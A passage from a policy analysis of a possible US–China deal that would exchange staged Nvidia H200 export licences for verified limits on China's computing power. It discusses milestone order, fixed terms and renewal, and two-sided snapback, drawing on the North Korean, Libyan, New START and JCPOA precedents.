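The order of the milestones can reduce this problem. China would give away relatively little by declaring its largest data centres first, because satellites can already see them. It could wait until a few tranches had arrived before declaring smaller sites or admitting inspectors to sensitive ones. The United States would prefer the opposite order, because China could most easily hide chips at small sites. Tang and Tran add that stricter monitoring gives a country more reason to worry about espionage and to rely on its own chips, so demanding too much too early might reduce Beijing's interest in the deal.

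Each milestone would also give Washington a chance to delay. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates access to millions of Nvidia chips. The first approvals came six months later and covered 35,000 chips. Phillips-Robins cites reports that Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to make their promised investments in the United States first, and that security concerns also slowed the approvals. He expected something similar with China, since every new provocation would be a reason to pause. If officials delayed five of the ten tranches by four months each, a schedule of about two years would take about three and a half.

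To prevent this, the agreement could release each tranche automatically after a set period, such as 30 days, unless inspectors had reported a specific failure. That leaves open what evidence inspectors would need. US law may soon make automatic release harder, because the AI Overwatch Act would require a separate notice to Congress for each licence.

Beijing can also cause delays, as it did with the H200s it left waiting in Hong Kong. Cancelling a tranche that China does not want would not punish it.

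The United States also takes a risk, because the first tranches might be enough for a military purpose. At full speed, 100,000 H200s could do as much computation in about eight hours as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, though in practice it would perhaps take a day. Analysing satellite images or guiding drones could take far fewer chips. Phillips-Robins doubts that the United States could stop chips changing hands inside China, regardless of a licence's terms about the buyer.

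This is a serious objection to selling the chips at all, but a weaker one to selling them in stages. China's armed forces can probably already get a few thousand chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier chips to China without linking them to particular companies, so a tranche of 100,000 would add less than a tenth to that number. The sales would matter more if the armed forces needed hundreds of thousands, but staging would then give inspectors some time to notice where the chips were going.

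### What happened in North Korea and Libya

The closest precedent for a long schedule of exchanged steps is the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States promised to arrange construction of two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. Both countries would also move towards normal relations.

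Negotiators left the hardest steps until late in the schedule. North Korea did not have to let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had already made until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, shortly before the key nuclear parts arrived. It would finish dismantling its old plants only when both new reactors were complete.

The freeze held for eight years and probably prevented North Korea from making enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. The United States delivered most of what it had promised late. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing. Oil shipments often fell behind schedule as the administration struggled to find the money, and Washington did not ease sanctions substantially until 2000. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, when the project was supposed to be a year from completion.

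By then US intelligence had concluded that North Korea was pursuing a second route to a bomb, by enriching uranium. The inspectors at Yongbyon could not have seen this work because it was happening elsewhere. American officials confronted the North Koreans in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped that December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

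Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement first, and each had some grounds. A compute schedule could fail in the same way. Inspectors could watch the declared data centres while China builds others, and the most revealing checks could be set for a stage the agreement never reaches. The North Korean case also shows that suspicions can be wrong. In 1998 US officials suspected that a site at Kumchang-ri contained an underground reactor. After Washington offered food aid, North Korea let an American team visit in May 1999, and the team found empty tunnels.

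Libya's disarmament went much faster. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In January 2004 an American plane took away the most sensitive nuclear documents and equipment, and in March a ship carried off more than 1,000 tonnes of other material. The United States lifted its travel ban in February, most trade sanctions in April and the remaining economic sanctions in September. By then it considered most of the disarmament work complete. Full diplomatic relations followed in 2006.

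Verification was easier in Libya than it would be in China, because Libya wanted to get rid of its equipment and some of it was still in crates. China would keep its data centres, so inspectors would have to return for as long as the agreement lasted. But China could respond if the relief stopped, whereas Libya had little left to bargain with after 2004. In November 2009 Libya used its remaining leverage by holding back its last highly enriched uranium for about a month, complaining that it had not received the rewards it expected.

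Libya also used instalments to put pressure on the United States. In 2003 it agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim of the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Of this, $4 million was due when the United Nations lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The United States missed the deadline for the last step, so Libya took back the final instalment, and the families had to wait for a new settlement in 2008. Under a compute agreement, China could similarly open each new group of data centres to inspectors only after the previous shipment of chips had arrived. A US official who delayed a shipment would then also delay American access to the sites.

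### The conditions on H200 licences

The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales to China, although China has not promised to limit its computing power in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what an exporter must show before officials will consider an H200 licence case by case. The exporter must keep sales under the cap of half of US shipments and certify that they will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and list any remote users in China, Russia and several other places. An independent laboratory based in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows.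 The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter must then find another before its applications can get case-by-case review again.

The exporter and its customers bear all these duties. The Chinese government does not have to declare data centres or admit inspectors. The laboratory tests take place before the chips leave the United States, so they do not show how many chips China has or how it uses them.

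Tang and Tran say the buyer checks are hard to enforce once the chips are in China, because companies can pass chips on or hide their real owners. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose building near Beijing was empty. Corporate records tied its owners to an investment firm under US restrictions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

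Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Still, if one BIS chief can speed up approvals, another could delay them. Under a compute agreement, inspectors whose reports go to both governments should therefore decide whether China has reached a milestone, leaving BIS only to issue the licences.

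The cap on sales would also need to change. Estimates of how many chips it allows range from just under 1 million H200s (cited by Tang and Tran) to as many as 2 million (Phillips-Robins and Tan). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that would allow sales only while the United States has at least ten times as much AI computing power as China. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio between 9 and 12 to 1, so sales might have to stop immediately. Under such a rule, China could keep to its ceiling and still lose a tranche because American companies had built fewer data centres than expected, or because analysts had raised their estimate of Huawei's output. Chips sold under a compute agreement would need an exemption from any such ratio, and the agreed ceiling would limit China's total instead.

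## Fixed terms and renewal

An open-ended supply of chips would avoid the problem of a last tranche. But chips and AI change so quickly that both governments would probably want an end date, when they could renew the deal, renegotiate it or let it lapse. An end date can make the American promise easier to believe, but it also means the promise expires.

### What an end date adds to a promise

A president who promises chips for two years is mostly promising his own conduct. If he promises them indefinitely, he is also committing successors he cannot control, and Beijing would be right to discount the later years heavily. But an end date gives the deal's opponents a reason to wait, because a new president who dislikes an agreement with a year left can let it lapse, whereas he would have to break an open-ended one to get rid of it.

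In the model of China's choice, an open-ended deal with a 20% yearly withdrawal risk was worth nothing to China. A five-year deal that China trusted completely would be worth about 3, or about 9 if knowing the end date in advance let companies halve their losses when the supply stopped. China would not completely trust any real deal, but a short deal that is kept can be worth more to it than a long one that will probably be broken.

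The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has the best-known account of why states limit the duration of agreements. Two governments may both gain from cooperating but not know how the gains will be divided in later years. If the agreement is permanent, one of them may end up with a bad deal and break it, or foresee that risk and refuse to sign. A limited term lets them see how the deal works and then renegotiate. But renegotiating takes time and effort, so they should choose shorter terms when they are more uncertain and longer terms when renegotiating is harder.

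Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but West Germany and Italy worried about its effect on their civilian nuclear industries. The negotiators settled on 25 years. By 1995 those fears had mostly faded, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

Koremenos also tested the idea on her random sample of agreements, which cover economics, security, human rights and the environment. States were more likely to set an end date when the subject made future gains hard to predict. This supports her account of why states choose limited terms, but it does not show that a limited term makes either side more likely to keep its word. The result also depends on someone's judgment of how uncertain each subject was.

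Terms of three to five years, with new numbers each time, seem to suit a chip deal better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's model of a single trial period followed by a permanent deal. West Germany could learn once how the treaty's inspections affected its industry, but the value of an H200 to China keeps changing with Huawei's progress, Nvidia's next products and new ways of training models.

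### New START

The New START treaty is a precedent for a fixed term that outlasted a president hostile to the agreement. It capped US and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each and took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, with the option of one extension of up to five years. Trump kept the treaty in force for all of his first term. His officials used the approaching end date to press for a broader deal that would include China, but the talks failed.

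Joe Biden took office 16 days before New START was due to expire. Two days before the deadline, he and Vladimir Putin extended it for the full five years. Biden did not need a Senate vote because the treaty, which the Senate had approved in 2010, allowed the extension. Without that clause, he would have needed 67 senators to approve an extension in about two weeks.

The extension did not preserve cooperation. Russia blocked the return of inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. It blamed American support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the treaty's numerical limits. The war explains this better than the approaching end date does. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

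A chip agreement could copy New START's extension clause but allow more than one extension, since New START could be extended only once and then needed a new treaty to continue. The drafters should also choose the end date more carefully. An end date a year into a presidential term would give a new administration time to read the inspectors' reports and negotiate, whereas with one two weeks after an inauguration, renewal would depend largely on who had just won the election.

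### The last months of a term

Suppose the illustrative deal runs for five years at 500,000 chips a year. In the earlier calculation, cheating was worth 250,000 chips to China and the United States had an 80% chance of detecting it, so the threat worked only while at least 312,500 chips were still to come. The threat would therefore fail in the last seven and a half months of the deal, or in about the last year if Washington took 20 weeks to act.

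The prospect of renewal can close this gap. Even on the last day of a five-year term, China would lose by cheating if complying raised its chance of another five years of chips by at least 12.5 percentage points. With one-year terms, complying would have to raise its chance of renewal by at least 62.5 points, counting only the next term. Longer terms therefore make renewal a stronger incentive, even when it is unlikely.

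Renewal deters cheating only if it depends on China's conduct. If Beijing expected renewal to depend on the next midterm elections or a tariff dispute, it would have little reason to comply in the final year. The United States could agree in advance to extend the deal on the same terms if inspectors have reported no unresolved breach.

Otherwise Washington can demand more at each expiry, and the longer Chinese companies have built around US chips, the more it can ask for, as Hawaii found when its sugar agreement came up for renewal. Investment would also fall near the end of a term. A company planning a data centre in the fourth year of a five-year deal could count on only one more year of supply, and would probably buy some of the chips from Huawei.

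### What happens if Congress does nothing

A statute that grants the relief has to specify what happens when the term ends and nobody acts. The relief could lapse each year unless Congress votes to renew it, or continue unless Congress votes to stop it.

Suppose Congress renews with a probability of 70% each year under the lapse rule, and disapproves with a probability of 5% under the continuation rule. These numbers are invented. The chance that relief survives four annual decisions is

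lapse rule: 0.70⁴ = 24%

continuation rule: 0.95⁴ = 81%

In the model, with K = 20 and no other source of withdrawal, relief is worth −5 to China at a 30% annual risk and 20 at a 5% annual risk. China should refuse the first deal and accept the second, even though the chips and the compute limit are the same in both.

The same Congress could plausibly produce both figures. Renewal and repeal both need the same votes, including 60 senators to end debate, and time on a crowded calendar. Under the lapse rule, 41 senators can end chip relief by blocking a renewal vote, and congressional leaders can end it by never scheduling one. Under the continuation rule, the deal's opponents would need to secure the votes and the floor time to end relief.

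Congress sometimes lets programmes lapse even when most of its members support them. The Generalized System of Preferences, which waives US tariffs on many developing countries' goods, has lapsed repeatedly. Congress has usually renewed it late and refunded the tariffs, but the programme lapsed again at the end of 2020 and Congress still had not renewed it four years later. A lapse in chip export relief would be harder to repair, because a refund could not make up for a year in which a Chinese company had gone without chips.

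The calculation treats each vote as independent, which exaggerates the danger. Suppose Congress is equally likely to be friendly throughout, renewing 95% of the time, or hostile throughout, renewing 45% of the time. Before the first vote, each renewal still has a 70% chance, but the chance of four renewals rises to 43%. After a vote or two, China would also learn which kind of Congress it faced, before it depended heavily on the chips.

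Relief is more likely to last if renewal votes are less frequent. If each vote has a 70% chance of passing, relief that needs a vote every year has a 4% chance of reaching its tenth year. With five-year terms it needs only one vote to get there, so the chance is 70%. Before 2002, low US tariffs on Chinese goods came up for renewal every year and were always renewed, yet exporters seem to have invested less because of the threat of losing them.

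Under the continuation rule, chips might keep flowing to China even if it were cheating, because a president who liked the deal could veto any disapproval by Congress. An annual report by inspectors could reduce this danger. Relief would continue automatically after a clean report, but after a report of an unresolved breach it would end unless Congress voted to keep it.

Sales could continue after a lapse. BIS would regain its discretion over licences, subject to any other laws in force, including the AI Overwatch Act's certifications if that bill passes in something like its April form.

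### The trade truces since 2025

The two governments have exchanged short-term relief since May 2025. That month Trump cut his emergency tariff on Chinese goods from 125% to 10% for about 90 days, and in August he added another 90, according to Mondaq's *Reducing the 20% IEEPA Fentanyl Tariffs on China to 10%* (2025). After Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October, they agreed on a year of relief. According to Trump's order, in the Federal Register's *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates Consistent With the Economic and Trade Arrangement* (2025), China promised to hold back export controls on rare earths and to buy American crops, and the United States promised to keep its higher tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026.

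The order allows Trump to change it if China fails to keep its promises. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. China therefore had a one-year American commitment, but the order gave it no legal way to hold Trump to that commitment if he raised the tariffs while China was complying.

The two governments extended this truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, largely on its existing terms. In May 2026 neither would confirm an extension, according to NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent announced one on 23 September after meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Bessent complained that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

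China announced its side of the extension on 9 November, the day before the deadline. Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026) lists what China kept on hold, including a 24% tariff on American goods, controls on certain minerals, fees on US-linked ships and measures against American companies. A 10% tariff stayed in place. The two sides had proposed cutting tariffs on $60 billion of goods but had not finalised the plan.

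The US Supreme Court had overturned Trump's emergency tariffs earlier in 2026 (Bloomberg, *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate*), so the US side of the extension consisted of other measures. Washington extended its pause on restrictions against China's maritime industry and on an export control called the Affiliates Rule, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

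The Affiliates Rule is the closest precedent for temporary relief from export controls. It extends licence requirements to foreign companies that listed organisations own by 50% or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in September 2025 and suspended it that November for a year. On 28 October 2026, five weeks after Bessent's announcement, BIS had still published no extension, so companies had to prepare for the rule's return with less than two weeks of the suspension left. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end date to 10 January 2027 without asking for public comment. The law firm Dechert's briefing *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the requirements return after that date unless BIS acts again.

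All three truces that have reached their end dates so far have led to another. On that record alone, Beijing might think renewal quite likely. But even with that record, a Chinese company would struggle to plan a data centre around terms of 90 days, 90 days, one year, and two months, because the investment takes years to pay off.

The truces also left each side free to act on matters they did not cover. During the truce, BIS issued its November rule on remote access to chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). On 25 November the United States proposed a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*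 (2026). Fakti's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the rate could reach 40% if talks fail and that the tariffs could begin in February or March, soon after the truce ends. A chip agreement with a firm end date would be just as easy to undercut if it covered only one BIS rule.

### Ceilings that move with technology

Relief can also lose value without anyone withdrawing it. The illustrative deal caps each chip at the performance of an H200. As Nvidia's newer chips improve and Huawei catches up, the right to buy H200s is worth less each year. Suppose that in the model China's yearly benefit starts at 10 and falls by 1 a year, while the yearly burden of the compute limit stays at 6. By the fifth year China gains nothing. The deal is then worth 8.3 to China instead of 40, even if the United States keeps every promise and China can leave without loss.

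One remedy is to tie the ceiling to the performance of China's own chips. Rhodium Group calls this a sliding scale and contrasts it with the Biden administration's policy of keeping the permitted performance fixed. On 25 August 2025 Moolenaar proposed a version in a letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published. US companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best it could make in commercially useful quantities. BIS would compare chips on processing power, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly assessment by US intelligence agencies. The proposal would also cap China's total computing power, including both imported and domestic chips, at 10% of the American total.

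Moolenaar designed this to constrain China by preserving an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap" in computing power and keeping Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. In the model's terms, he wanted a small b and a large K, which is close to the worst combination for China. An agreement could still use his moving ceiling, but with a different number and a different judge.

Pegging the ceiling to Chinese chips has drawbacks for both sides. Rhodium Group points out that the peg gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei, since each Chinese advance would force Washington to loosen its rules. China would mainly gain more chips rather than better ones.

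A ratio of national computing power depends heavily on estimates. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that US spy agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial counting, and that an error in a yearly figure would wrongly approve or block a year of orders. Because chips last for years, the effects would continue after the error was corrected. The two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, 200,000 and 800,000 chips, could lead to very different import limits. Suppose, with invented totals, that a 10% rule allows China 1 million H100-equivalents and that China already has 400,000 without that year's Huawei chips. An H200 does about as much calculation as an H100 and about 32% more than Huawei's 910C. China could then import roughly 450,000 H200s under the lower estimate and none under the higher one.

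Inspectors could check China's chips under a compute agreement, which would make the count more accurate. But if the agreement set China's limit as a ratio to the American total, the limit would depend on how fast American companies build, so Beijing would have to trust an American count too. A ceiling in absolute numbers, revised at each renewal, would be simpler.

The performance ceiling could instead trail American products by a fixed time. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite reports that the Trump administration planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. An agreement could let China buy any chip that has been on sale for two years. Launch dates are public, so neither government would need an intelligence estimate to apply the rule. Relief would also keep its value as technology advanced. Critics object that old American chips are still better than anything China makes, though that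 objection is weaker when a ceiling on China's total computing power is in force. But Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in late 2024, so this rule would let China buy them almost immediately, which Trump has often ruled out and the April text of the AI Overwatch Act would forbid.

| Performance ceiling | How it moves | Main risk for China | Main risk for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the H200 | It stays still | Relief loses value each year | China loses interest in complying |
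| China's best mass-produced chip | Rises as Huawei improves | Imports are never much better than Chinese chips | Chinese progress forces looser rules |
| Ratio of national compute | Changes as both countries build | A revised estimate stops sales | A low estimate lets in too many chips |
| Two years behind US chips | Rises with each US launch | Congress forbids newer chips | China gets chips far better than its own |

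### Should the relief and the limit end together?

The side whose obligation ends first gains. If chip relief ended while the compute limit continued, China would remain restrained but receive nothing new in return. The trusted five-year deal is worth about 9 to China. That value falls to 5.6 if the limit outlasts the relief by one year, to 2.5 if by two, and to slightly below zero if by three. Congress might still prefer a similar arrangement, with a permanent limit and relief that needs a vote every year.

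If the limit on China ended before the export relief did, the United States would be selling chips that China could use without restriction. American critics of the JCPOA objected that some limits on Iran would expire while sanctions relief continued, and senators would surely object to the same thing here.

The natural starting point is therefore to set the same date for both. This would also reduce the temptation to cheat in the final months, because if China will be free of the ceiling in March anyway, hiding a data centre the previous October gains it only a few months' head start.

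But even if the obligations end on the same day, some of their effects would last longer. Chips delivered in the last month would be useful for about four more years, free of any ceiling, so American negotiators could reasonably ask for the limit to last somewhat longer than the deliveries. Chinese negotiators could answer that the United States would keep everything it had learned about Chinese data centres. As a compromise, the two governments could decide on renewal a year before the end date. If either refused to renew, both the deliveries and the limit would continue for that last year, giving Chinese companies time to find other suppliers and American officials time to prepare for the end of the limit.

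A gap of a few weeks between expiry dates matters much less, and may help whoever decides last. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports ends 17 days after the rest of the truce. In November 2026, Beijing could therefore hold a summit with Trump and see Washington extend its own measures before renewing the minerals relief.

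## Snapback that binds both sides

One government might break the agreement early, even if the chip sales and the compute limit were due to end on the same day. Snapback is a procedure that restores suspended restrictions quickly, without a new agreement. The best-known example comes from the JCPOA, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme while the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union agreed to sanctions relief. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) sets out the procedure. It also declares that the deal should not set a precedent for any other state, but the deal is still the closest precedent for a compute agreement.

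### What each side promised Iran, and when

Iran had to act first. It removed most of its centrifuges, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed these steps in January 2016, and the United Nations, the European Union and the United States began sanctions relief the same day. The remaining steps had fixed dates.

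| Date | Planned step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN limits on conventional arms end | They ended |
| October 2023 | UN limits on missile exports end, and Washington seeks laws ending some sanctions | The missile limits ended, but the United States had left |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231 ends, and snapback with it | Sanctions had returned three weeks earlier |

The American relief was the easiest to undo. The Council terminated its old sanctions resolutions, but the United States stopped applying most of its sanctions laws without repealing them. The administration promised "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal and promised to refrain from reimposing the sanctions "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". This wording left Congress free to impose them again.

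### How the sanctions could return

A government that thought another was breaking the deal could complain to a joint commission, which had 15 days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days to resolve it, while a three-member board prepared a non-binding opinion. The commission then had up to five days to consider that opinion. A government still dissatisfied could stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", or do both.

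The notification started a 30-day period in which the Council had to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. Russia and China can normally veto new sanctions, but here a veto could only block the continuation of relief, so any of the five permanent members could bring the sanctions back.

The two stages together take 65 days. Under the illustrative deal of 500,000 chips a year, about 89,000 chips would reach China in that time, less than one of the ten scheduled tranches. American negotiators could probably accept that delay, especially if exporters held the chips in a warehouse outside China until the complaint was settled.

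The resolution also protected contracts that companies had already signed, but only if the work was consistent with the old sanctions as well as the new deal. That condition removed much of the protection. A Chinese company ordering chips would want a clearer promise, although a promise to complete every signed order would also benefit a party that cheated.

### The American exit

Trump bypassed this procedure in May 2018, when he announced that the United States was leaving the JCPOA, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The American relief depended on waivers that he could stop signing, so he did not need to convince a commission or the Council. US sanctions returned in two steps by November.

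A US law also gave Trump regular occasions to reconsider the deal. Rosaleen Carroll explains in a 2024 commentary for the Stimson Center that the president had to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days, under conditions broader than those of the JCPOA, and did not need evidence to decline. In October 2017 Trump declined on the ground that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had done. Congress did not act, but he had shown that he could withhold certification without accusing Iran of a specific breach. A chip statute that required regular certification could give a president the same opportunity.

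European governments tried to keep the deal alive by setting up a company to handle trade with Iran. But US secondary sanctions penalise foreign companies that do business with a sanctioned country, and European companies would not risk losing their American customers. The trading company eventually closed. Iran kept to its limits for about a year after the US exit and then began to exceed them.

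### What happened when governments used snapback

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do so. The resolution named the United States as a participant and had no rule removing a country that withdrew. Most Security Council members still rejected the claim, but the missing rule was a serious drafting error because it let a government that had abandoned its own promises argue that it could still punish the other side.

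Britain, France and Germany held back for longer. According to *What Are "Snapback Sanctions" and What Comes Next?* (2025), a briefing by the US advocacy group J Street, they did not want to punish Iran for a breakdown that the United States had started, and they hoped to use the threat of snapback to obtain a new agreement. In January 2020 they began the dispute process, then extended its discussion stage indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's timeline.

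The Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) relays the IAEA's finding that Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, against a JCPOA limit of 3.67%, and had accumulated nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, after which Iran restricted inspections. The three European governments then offered to delay snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The JCPOA did not require Iran to negotiate a new deal with the United States, which had left the agreement.

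On 28 August the Europeans notified the Council, 51 days before the snapback power would expire. Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency in October, and J Street reports that the Europeans wanted to finish before then. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin, and the old sanctions returned on 27 September.

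An expiry date pressures whoever holds a snapback power to use it before it lapses. The Europeans might have waited longer if they could have kept the power while talks continued. A compute agreement could let either government extend the power for a few months while a complaint is pending. The extension would also have to keep the relief in place, or Washington could prolong its threat while withholding the relief.

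Russia and China refused to accept the result, arguing that the Europeans had not completed the dispute process and had broken their own commitments to Iran. Resolution 2231 and the JCPOA differ on the first point. The resolution required only a notification from a participant, while the JCPOA expected the complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process. The Europeans had the better case under the resolution, and *Snapback*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that they were fully within their rights. But the difference between the two texts gave Russia and China a basis for their objection.

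The sanctions have also been hard to enforce. The UN Secretary-General proposed experts to monitor them, but the Council never approved the appointments. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US resolution to extend the experts' mandate, although 11 members supported it (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). Two weeks later the US said it would pursue a monitoring body outside the UN (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Regardless of enforcement, snapback had a limited economic effect because most of the pressure on Iran came from American sanctions that had returned in 2018. It also did not bring the inspectors back.

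China voted for Resolution 2231, giving up its veto over the return of sanctions, but later called the use of the procedure "null and void". American senators would cite this against any compute agreement that relied on Beijing accepting an adverse verdict. But Washington could restore its chip controls even if Beijing rejected the procedure. It would need allies' cooperation only if the relief also covered goods such as Dutch chipmaking machines.

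### Was the JCPOA one-sided?

Carroll argues that the JCPOA was deeply imbalanced because Iran faced the automatic return of UN sanctions if it cheated, while the agreement attached no real consequence to an American withdrawal. The Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) describes a similar complaint from Iranian hardliners, who say the governments that broke the deal were able to punish the one that had kept it.

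The criticism goes slightly too far. Iran had declared that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, and it eventually stopped, so the United States did lose the limits and much of the inspection that it had obtained in 2015. But Iran's freedom to respond was limited. Its negotiators defend its enrichment as a lawful remedy for the American exit, but the Europeans cited the same enrichment when they restored UN sanctions. The JCPOA did not specify how far a wronged party could go before its response became a new breach. Enriching to 60% was an extreme response, but without an agreed limit, each side could claim to be acting under the deal.

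Defenders of snapback reply that the United States would not have granted relief without it. FDD, a think tank that campaigned to restore the sanctions, quotes Barack Obama in its *FAQ* (2025) promising in July 2015 that the United States could override Iran's objections without help from Russia or China. His administration needed such reassurances because the deal was unpopular. A poll that Carroll cites found that 33% of Americans approved of it and 45% disapproved. The deal survived in Congress because 42 Democratic senators blocked a vote on a resolution against it.

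Nobody can show how many of those senators would have defected without snapback, but the reply is plausible. Russia and China were unlikely to promise in advance to vote for new sanctions, and few American politicians would have accepted sanctions relief if those two countries could veto the sanctions' return. The argument justifies an automatic penalty for Iranian cheating, but it gives no reason to omit one for American withdrawal. In a compute agreement, senators would insist on an automatic penalty for Chinese cheating, and China would need some version of one for American withdrawal.

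The Security Council needed snapback because 15 governments had to act together, but BIS can restore its chip controls within days, so a fast snapback procedure would add little to American power. China would benefit only if the procedure were the sole lawful way to end the relief early, which would require writing it into the statute that orders BIS to license the chips.

### The dispute rules in the Phase One trade deal

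The Phase One trade deal, which the United States and China signed in January 2020, already has dispute rules that apply equally to both. Either government can file a complaint, and officials at successively higher levels, ending with the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice-premier, have roughly three months to settle it.

The deal has no neutral panel. If talks fail, the complaining government may suspend one of its own obligations or take another measure it considers proportionate. The accused government may not retaliate if it believes the complainant acted in good faith. If it believes the complainant acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement.

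These rules avoid one weakness of Resolution 2231, because a government can suspend a single obligation instead of bringing everything back at once. But each government decides for itself whether the other has complied and whether the other's accusations are honest. In a chip agreement, Washington could accuse China of hiding a data centre, stop chip sales and call this proportionate. Beijing would then have to accept the loss or leave the agreement, and an administration that wanted the deal to end would be happy with either.

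The record of the Phase One trade deal gives little reason for confidence. China promised to raise its purchases of American goods and services by $200 billion over two years, compared with 2017. By the economist Chad Bown's count, it made about 58% of the total purchases it had promised. The pandemic began just as the deal took effect, which explains part of the shortfall. Neither government publicly took a complaint through every stage of the deal's dispute process. In October 2025 the US Trade Representative instead opened an investigation of China's compliance under Section 301, the law Washington had used for its earlier tariffs. A compute agreement would need to forbid governments from bypassing its dispute rules in this way, or the rules would bind only a government that chose to use them.

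### A reciprocal procedure for the illustrative deal

Under a reciprocal version, a breach by either side would have a consequence. Either government could complain, and inspectors whose reports go to both would have 30 days to investigate. The result would depend on what they found and on whether Washington waited for them to finish.

| Event | Chip relief | Compute limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
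| Inspectors confirm that China cheated or blocked them | US export controls return | China must still correct the breach | Loss of the chips |
| The United States ends relief without such a finding | Ends | Ends the same day | A listed penalty on the United States |
| Inspectors cannot reach a conclusion | Pauses for up to 90 days | Pauses for the same period | None |

The last row matters because a government acting in bad faith would aim for deadlock. If deadlock restored the export controls and kept the limit in place, a president could file a baseless complaint and leave China bound. If deadlock let chip sales continue, China could cheat and then block a finding that it had. Pausing both obligations during a deadlock gives each side something to lose. But the pause would have to end, because a permanent one would let a president leave the agreement without incurring the penalty. After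 90 days, Washington would have to resume sales or withdraw openly.

The history of the JCPOA suggests several more rules. A government that withdraws should lose the right to invoke snapback. One document should set the threshold for a complaint. Once the United States has left without cause, nothing China builds afterwards should count as a breach. Here too, a halt in licensing should count as withdrawal.

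A snapback that binds both sides works only if the two governments can agree on what counts as proof that China cheated. Without that agreement, China would deny cheating and might impose the penalty anyway.

### Would the penalties hurt?

The simplest penalty for withdrawing relief is to release China from the limit. Beijing could do this without anyone's permission, and the United States would lose what it had received in exchange for the relief. How much that would hurt depends on who is president. A president who fears very large training runs, or who values the inspections, would lose a lot. One who thinks the United States would easily win an unrestricted race might welcome the end of the limit, especially if it also freed American companies from a ceiling of their own. Such a president would also be more likely to withdraw relief, so the penalty would be weakest against the presidents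 China most needs to deter.

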